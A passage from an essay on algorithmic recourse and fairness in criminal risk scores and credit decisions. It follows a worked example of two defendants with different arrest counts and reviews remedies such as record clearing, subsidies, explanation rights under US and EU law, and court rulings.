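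In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen also objects to the duty. He distinguishes several versions of it and argues that decisions made with algorithms rarely breach some of them.

Eidelson would replace the duty with a concern about the future. When inequality follows racial lines, people start to use race as a sign of ability or danger. Those they exclude then have less reason to invest in skills, which seems to confirm the stereotype. Segregation concentrates the damage, because people's opportunities depend partly on how their neighbours and relatives are doing. Decisions that strengthen this inequality are therefore harmful, whatever caused it.

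This supports the argument about recourse without requiring anyone to trace Dana's arrests to particular officers. But it depends on consequences, which can also count against lenient treatment. In Eidelson's example, a bank relaxes its mortgage criteria to help a disadvantaged group, but many of the new borrowers default and end up worse off than if the bank had refused them.

### Comparing people in the same circumstances

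The economist John Roemer offers a way to separate people's choices from their circumstances. *Luck Egalitarianism and Political Solidarity* (2007) describes his aim as equal treatment for people who have acted with a comparable degree of responsibility, "regardless of their circumstances". His method divides people into groups by circumstances for which they aren't responsible, then ranks each person within their group. People with the same rank in different groups count as having acted equally responsibly, even if their results differ.

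Suppose Ruth and Dana belong to different groups of five people. Conduct varies in the same way in both groups, but police make arrests for 20 percent of acts in Ruth's group and 40 percent in Dana's.

| Rank in group | Arrestable acts in ten years | Priors in Ruth's group | Priors in Dana's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 (Ruth) | 4 (Dana) |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
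| 5 | 20 | 4 | 8 |

Ruth and Dana both rank third in their groups, so Roemer's method treats them alike. The woman in Ruth's group with four priors has the same count as Dana, but she ranks last and has committed twice as many acts as Dana. If the court replaced each defendant's count with that of the person at the same rank in Ruth's group, Dana would have two priors and the treatment programme would free her. The court wouldn't need to estimate how readily the police arrest each group.

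But the same counts could arise without biased policing. If police arrested everyone for 20 percent of their acts and Dana's group offended twice as often, Dana would still have four priors and rank third, but she would have committed 20 acts and Ruth only 10. Roemer's method would still treat them alike, because it counts a group's typical conduct as part of its members' circumstances. Treating them alike is defensible when deciding how much to blame Dana, if poverty explains why her group offends more. It would mislead a court that wants to know how likely she is to commit another crime.

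The result also depends on which features define the groups. Grouping by race alone compares a rich Black defendant with a poor one. Adding income, schooling and neighbourhood makes the comparison fairer but the groups smaller. With enough features, each person is alone in her group and her rank is meaningless.

### Prediction from an unequal past

The legal scholar Sandra Mayson thinks many critics of risk scores misunderstand where the racial inequality comes from. They propose leaving out inputs that correlate with race, adjusting algorithms to equalise predictions between races, or giving up algorithms. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), Mayson calls these strategies "at best superficial and at worst counterproductive". All prediction uses the past to guess the future, so in a racially unequal society any method carries past inequality forward. Judges who rely on their own impressions also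 do this, and an algorithm only makes it easier to see.

Suppose the court stops counting Dana's priors and scores her on employment instead. If employers have turned her away because of her race, discrimination still raises her score.

This is a good reason not to treat arrests as the only feature that reflects past injustice. It is a weaker objection to the argument about recourse, because features can reflect the same injustice and still differ in whether people can change them. Dana may be unemployed because of discrimination and still find a job next month, but she can do almost nothing about her arrest count.

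Mayson's conclusions are stricter than the argument about recourse in one respect, because she holds that a risk nobody can measure without racial distortion can't justify state coercion at all. Where officials can measure a risk reliably, she wants them to respond with support rather than restraint whenever possible. A high score would then work more like a medical prognosis. If Dana's four priors got her a place in a treatment programme instead of keeping her in jail, she would have much less reason to want the score reversed.

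### Accuracy and public safety

Giving prior arrests less weight usually makes predictions less accurate, and the errors harm both defendants and victims. Suppose a court detains 100 of every 1,000 defendants. With its most accurate score, 60 of the 100 would have committed a violent crime if released. With a score that ignores criminal history, only 45 would have. The court then detains 15 more people who would not have committed a violent crime, and releases 15 more who do. If defendants and victims mostly come from the same neighbourhoods, both harms fall on the communities that the change was supposed to help.

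The case for agency over time also applies to potential victims, since people who fear violence can't plan freely. Hellman accepts that safety can outweigh the reason not to compound injustice. Her example is someone whose abusive partner was himself abused. His past is a reason to give him time to seek help, but not a strong enough reason to stay with him and risk being hurt.

Safety can therefore be the special justification the argument requires, but only for some uses of an arrest record. Several recent robberies may indicate enough danger to justify detaining someone who can't change her score, but marijuana arrests from ten years ago almost certainly don't. Dana's two extra arrests don't indicate more danger, so safety can't justify holding them against her. The justification also depends on what the court does with the score, because a risk that justifies weekly check-ins may not justify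 months in jail.

### Whether recourse shifts the burden onto individuals

Another criticism is that offering recourse makes individuals responsible for fixing problems that institutions caused. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a fire that spreads quickly through an apartment building because the developer broke fire regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire wouldn't have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountains. The tenants could follow this advice in their next apartment, but it hides the developer's fault.

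They think recourse can hide fault in the same way. In another example, a bank refuses a 65-year-old applicant mainly because of his age. It could truthfully tell him that he would have got the loan with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income, which would give him something to do. If it told him instead that his age was the main reason, he might have grounds for a legal challenge. For COMPAS, they argue that any explanation focused on the individual can draw attention away from those responsible, who probably include the people behind neighbourhood policing practices.

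An institution can also choose the advice that suits it. Thousands of changes might reverse one decision by a complex model, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh warn that companies can search through them for explanations that hide bias. They call this explanation hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers try different choices of data and analysis until one gives a statistically significant result.

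Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, who defend recourse, agree that researchers have made it too individualistic. They describe a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment. The patient can't concentrate long enough to challenge the decision, so recourse has to include actions family and friends can take on the patient's behalf.

The natural reply is that recourse and reform are compatible. Dana can finish a treatment programme this year while other people press the police to change, and keeping the advice from her wouldn't make the police fairer. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh don't oppose such advice, but they want institutions always to explain the main reasons for a decision as well, and to call the advice a recommendation so that nobody mistakes it for the explanation.

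That would help Dana, although an accurate account of her score might include her four priors but omit the policing behind them. It also wouldn't stop a court from treating widespread recourse as proof that its system is fair. Under the five-year rule, for example, an auditor could correctly report that both women have recourse without mentioning that only Dana has to offend less, because the police arrest her more readily.

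## What institutions and the law can change

Dana can't change how readily the police arrest her, but other people can change that and much else that affects her score. Her conduct and police decisions together produce arrests. Officials record the arrests, a developer turns the record into a feature, the model weights the feature to compute a score, and a judge acts on the score. Somebody controls each of these steps, which are arrows in the causal graph.

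| Step | Possible remedy | Who controls it | Effect on Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct to arrest | enforce the law equally | police, city governments | fewer future arrests, but still 4 priors |
| Arrest to record | seal or expunge old arrests | legislatures, courts | a lower count at once, if she is eligible and the court can't see cleared arrests |
| Record to feature | count only convictions or recent arrests | the developer, the court that buys the score | a lower count, now or as arrests age |
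| Feature to score | give each prior less weight | the developer | at a weight of 0.75, the treatment programme frees her |
| Score to decision | supervise people instead of detaining them | judges, legislatures | release with the same score |

Fair policing removes a cause of the inequality, but it is slow to help people who already have records. If the police started treating both women alike tomorrow and both kept offending as before, Dana's expected count would take five years to match Ruth's, even under a five-year count.

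Counting convictions instead of arrests helps less than it seems to. Suppose half of each woman's arrests led to a conviction, so Ruth has one and Dana has two. The court would now release Ruth immediately, while Dana would still need the treatment programme. Dana's count is still twice Ruth's because prosecutors only see people whom the police have arrested. If the court also halved the other numbers in its rule, both women would get the same results as before. Counting convictions helps more when officers arrest Dana without cause and prosecutors drop those cases.

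Institutions can also promise to honour their advice. A court could apply its current rule to anyone who starts the programme now, even if it replaces the model before they finish. The burden of updating the model then falls on the institution that chose to update it. Researchers more often protect people from model updates by recommending changes that will still work under a different model. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) finds, in theory and in experiments, that this requirement disproportionately harms underrepresented groups.

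### A subsidy that changes no decision

Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that a fairness constraint on a model puts the cost on whoever uses it, such as a bank that must offer credit cards to people it would otherwise refuse. They suggest considering societal interventions as well, which change the process that generates the data rather than the model.

They illustrate this with the earlier example of a credit-card issuer, whose refused applicants need about $16,000 more income on average in the group with more varied incomes and $8,000 more in the other. The intervention adds a payment to the equation for income:

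$$X := (2 - A)\,U_X + s\,T\,\mathbb{1}\{U_X < t\}$$

Here $A$ is 0 for the more varied group and 1 for the other, and $U_X$ is a person's individual term. $T$ is 1 for people selected for the scheme, who all belong to the more varied group, and 0 for everyone else. The last factor is 1 if $U_X$ is below the threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is the size of the payment.

In the main example, the scheme selects the whole group, with $t = -0.75$ and $s = 1.5$. If one unit is $10,000, everyone in the group who is more than $15,000 below the cutoff receives $15,000. The payment never takes anyone over the cutoff, so the issuer refuses the same people as before.

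About 23 percent of the group qualifies. The average shortfall among its refused members falls from about $16,000 to $9,200, which narrows the gap between the groups from $8,000 to about $1,200. This small gap remains under von Kügelgen and colleagues' equations, although they say that the subsidy makes the required effort the same in both groups. No other threshold does better when the payment is the largest that changes no decision.

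The scheme costs about $3,400 per member of the group, including members whom the issuer approves. Among schemes of this kind, the one that narrows the gap most must also be the most expensive, because a dollar paid to any refused person lowers the group's average shortfall by the same amount. For the same reason, the average can't show who should get the money.

A flat payment also treats similar people very differently. Someone $15,100 below the cutoff receives $15,000 and then needs only $100 more, while someone $14,900 below it receives nothing. Paying each refused person half their shortfall would avoid this. It would cost about $4,000 per member, close the gap completely and leave each refused person with the same shortfall as their counterfactual twin.

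Recipients still don't get a credit card, and some would probably prefer the card to the money. But as von Kügelgen and colleagues note, approving people who can't pay their bills can harm them as well as the bank.

Paying only one group may also be unlawful if the groups are racial. In the United States, lenders can sometimes favour a disadvantaged group through a special-purpose credit program. A federal rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 added prohibitions and conditions for these programs, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. Instead paying everyone more than $15,000 below the cutoff, whatever their group, would still narrow the gap in the example to about $3,200.

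No payment can lower Dana's arrest count, and paying for her place in the treatment programme wouldn't free her.

### Help over several rounds of decisions

A single payment may not have a lasting effect if one group keeps falling behind. Gumucio and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness*, plan help over several rounds of decisions while leaving the model unchanged. Their examples of help include training courses, career counselling and mentoring. Their system, SCARF, recommends a sequence of changes for each person, within a budget for the whole population. It learns to minimise

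$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{ST}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{LT}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{imp}}$$

$L_{\text{ST}}$ measures the difference in approval rates between groups in each round. $L_{\text{LT}}$ measures how far apart the groups' features are. $L_{\text{imp}}$ falls as more people get favourable predictions. Each of the three $\lambda$ values sets the weight of one goal.

Gumucio and Zhang prove that spreading help over time is never worse than saving it all for the last round if extra help has diminishing returns. Suppose the benefit of a payment is the square root of its size. One payment of $100 produces a benefit of 10, while four payments of $25 produce 5 each, or 20 in total. The proof also assumes that nobody's features change without help. The result therefore doesn't strictly apply to the researchers' own simulations, where features drift from round to round by amounts that depend on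 the group.

The tests of SCARF used simulated people and Taiwanese credit records, and every round after the first was simulated. A model trained to equalise approval rates did so at first, but the groups' features rapidly moved apart. SCARF kept those features closer together. On the simulated data, its differences in approval rates were slightly larger than that model's at first but nearly as small by the end. Larger budgets narrowed the gaps further. SCARF's accuracy averaged 86 percent, compared with 84 percent for a method that changes the model, but the second figure varied so widely that the difference doesn't mean much.

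The budget covers the "cost or effort" of following a recommendation, so it doesn't separate what an agency spends from what the person has to do. Paying for someone's course could use as much of the budget as telling her to work nights. SCARF also can't act on immutable features, so it could never lower a lifetime arrest count.

### Clearing a record

A legislature can lower that count by changing what stays on the record. Sealing hides a record from most people who might look it up. Expungement destroys the record or treats it as if it never existed, although states use the terms differently. About one in three American adults has a criminal record, according to *Clean Slate, Dirty Data* (Chien, 2025).

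In most states, people can petition to have certain records cleared, which makes an arrest record actionable for someone who qualifies. But Hustedt, Bechtel and Lattimore explain in *Understanding the Intent and Impact* (2025) that petitions are typically burdensome and often costly. In a 2020 study of Michigan, J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found that only 6.5 percent of eligible people had their convictions expunged within five years of qualifying. Recourse software that assumed every eligible person would petition successfully would badly overstate how many people it could help.

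Automatic clearing makes the state responsible for finding and clearing eligible records. The record becomes a mutable but not actionable feature, because it changes without the person doing anything. By Chien's count, around half of all states must clear some records automatically. The Clean Slate Initiative, which campaigns for these laws, uses stricter criteria, including that a law cover arrests and misdemeanours. By late 2026, its *State Campaigns* listed 14 states and Washington, D.C., with Missouri the most recent. At the end of 2025, its *States of Clean Slate* counted more than 18 million people on a path to full or partial sealing.

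Many people still don't qualify for automatic clearing. Most of these laws exclude certain violent crimes, according to Brookings' *Clean slate laws boost the economy and public safety*. People who don't qualify have to petition instead, often after completing their sentence, and may have to wait five, seven or ten years if the record is for an eligible violent felony. Hustedt and colleagues add that complicated criteria have delayed automatic clearing, because officials struggle to identify which records qualify. For example, a state needs complete probation data to apply a rule that depends on whether someone finished probation.

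Clearing a record can lead to what is known in recourse research as acceptance without improvement, because it changes a person's score at once without changing their conduct. Suppose the state clears all arrests more than five years old, leaving Ruth with one prior and Dana with two. The court would release Ruth immediately and Dana once she finished the programme, although clearing the arrests would not make either woman less likely to offend.

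How much this costs in public safety depends, as before, on whether the cleared arrests reflected policing or dangerous conduct.

A clean record might also improve someone's prospects. In Michigan, Prescott and Starr found that wages rose by more than 22 percent within a year of expungement, relative to the earlier trend. But people may petition just when they are about to look for better work, which could explain some of the rise. In a 2024 study, the economist Amanda Agan and colleagues examined laws that cleared or hid existing records and found no improvement in employment on average, except in gig work. Their study is better evidence about automatic clearing, which also reaches people who never applied. They suggest that a record damages a career early, in ways that are hard to undo later.

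The evidence on reoffending is weaker. About 4 percent of people who received an expungement in Michigan had a new conviction within five years. But they had already waited at least five years and persuaded a judge to grant the expungement, so they were a low-risk group, and we can't conclude from this figure that expungement reduced reoffending.

Hiding records can also widen racial gaps in hiring. Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after laws stopped them from asking about criminal records on application forms. Among employers that had asked, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43 percent more afterwards. Employers who could no longer see a record probably guessed from race. Automatic clearing might have a similar effect, at least where employers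 know that many records have been cleared.

For Dana, the bigger problem is that sealing often leaves records visible to police, prosecutors and courts, so it could help her with an employer's screening model without changing her risk score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that covers background checks, doesn't limit what a court can see either. It generally stops background-check companies from reporting arrests more than seven years old, but it allows them to report convictions of any age and exempts checks for jobs paying $75,000 or more.

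### Correcting a record and contesting a decision

Correction is available only when the data contain an error, but unlike recourse, it doesn't require the person or her circumstances to change. If a background check lists the arrest of another woman with Dana's name, Dana can ask the company to remove it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives her a procedure for disputing inaccurate information, and European data protection law includes a similar right. She could also seek correction if a company kept reporting an arrest after a court had expunged it.

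But Dana's record is accurate, because the police did arrest her four times. It is misleading only when used to compare her conduct with Ruth's, and a right to correct errors doesn't cover that.

Contesting a decision means arguing that it is wrong even if the data are right. Dana could accept every entry on her record and still argue that four arrests in ten years don't justify detention, or that the court should discount them because officers patrol her street heavily. She wouldn't need to find an error or change her conduct, so this option remains open to someone whose record is accurate and can't change.

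Contesting a decision only helps if someone with the power to change it will listen. It also takes evidence that a defendant rarely has, such as arrest rates for people who behave the same way in different neighbourhoods. It would also help her to show the judge a proof that her prediction is fixed, meaning that nothing she does can lower her score enough to change it.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

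To contest a decision, a person usually needs to know the reasons for it. The main American and European laws on explaining decisions don't require any of those reasons to be something the person can change.

The most detailed duty applies to American lenders under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision, and an applicant who is refused is entitled to the specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, explains the duty in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even if its connection with repayment isn't obvious, as with the age of the applicant's car. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

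Some of these reasons can be impossible to act on. If a lender automatically refuses someone because she is a minor or has declared bankruptcy, it has to say so. This rule helps applicants contest refusals, because it stops a lender from hiding an objectionable reason behind more useful advice. The bank that refused a 65-year-old mainly because of his age couldn't tell him only about his debt and income.

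The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant hadn't lived at their address long enough, or how much longer they would have needed.

One accepted way to choose the reasons is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who barely passed. For the lender that requires salary plus five times savings to reach $225,000, suppose people who barely pass average $80,000 in salary and $29,000 in savings. The applicant with a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in savings is $5,000 short on salary and $4,000 short on savings, which counts as $20,000 when multiplied by five. The lender would list savings first, although a $10,000 raise would also get her approved if she saved $3,000 of it. A responsiveness score would be more useful to her in deciding what to do,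 but the lender doesn't have to provide one.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed how the duty applies to complex algorithms. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025, but that didn't repeal the regulation. Judging by Cooley's list of the main changes, the amendments that took effect in July 2026 concern other parts of the regulation.

One of those amendments removed the "effects test". Under that test, a lender could be liable for using a neutral-looking factor, such as one downstream of race, that disadvantaged a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. An applicant can still learn that such a factor counted against her, but she can no longer use the regulation's effects test to challenge it.

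### Arrest records in hiring

American employers have also lost federal guidance on using arrest records. In 2012, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, advised that an arrest doesn't prove that someone committed a crime. Employers could consider the conduct behind an arrest if it made the person unfit for the job, but shouldn't reject someone just for being arrested. For convictions, the agency recommended considering how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involved.

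The EEOC voted to rescind the guidance in October 2026 (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The underlying statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, hasn't changed. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue under it over policies that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group. But federal support for such claims has weakened. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on unintentional discrimination were unconstitutional, according to the law firm Amundsen Davis.

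The guidance never required employers to give applicants reasons they could act on, even while it was in force. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that plans to reject an applicant because of a background check must first give her a copy of the report. This helps her find errors, but it doesn't help applicants whose records are accurate.

### Explanation rights in the European Union

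The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it permits such decisions, it generally gives people the right to have a human step in, to state their view and to contest the result. Article 15 gives them a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

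In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that the information a person receives about an automated decision must explain the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. The court suggested that telling the person how different data would have led to a different result might be sufficient, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But it didn't say that the person must be able to change those data, so "you would have been approved if you were ten years younger" could apparently qualify.

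The GDPR doesn't cover the work of police and criminal courts. A separate directive restricts fully automated decisions there but doesn't require recourse either.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in lending, hiring and criminal justice, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, which could include a lifetime arrest count.

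It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, but recent amendments postponed the rules on classifying and operating these high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendments didn't postpone Article 86, so on its face it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them aren't yet in effect. The amendments also postponed the duty to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, and people who don't know a system was involved are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

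### Court rulings on risk scores

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known American ruling on risk scores, a Wisconsin man argued that a judge had violated his right to due process by considering his COMPAS score at sentencing, partly because the company behind it kept the formula secret. The state's supreme court disagreed and allowed judges to consider the score, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required a written warning that the formula is secret and that some studies had questioned whether such scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.

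The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records behind his score, which protects a defendant whose file contains a mistake. A defendant with an accurate file can still argue that other facts matter more than the score, but without the formula she can't tell how much her arrests counted toward it or whether anything she does could offset them.

Canada's Supreme Court put more responsibility on the institution in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). By law, the prison service had to take all reasonable steps to ensure its information about prisoners was accurate. The court held that the service had breached this duty by relying on risk assessments without checking whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners. A ruling like this would help Dana if her score predicted new arrests poorly for people like her, but much less if the score was accurate because the police were likely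 to keep arresting her more readily than Ruth.
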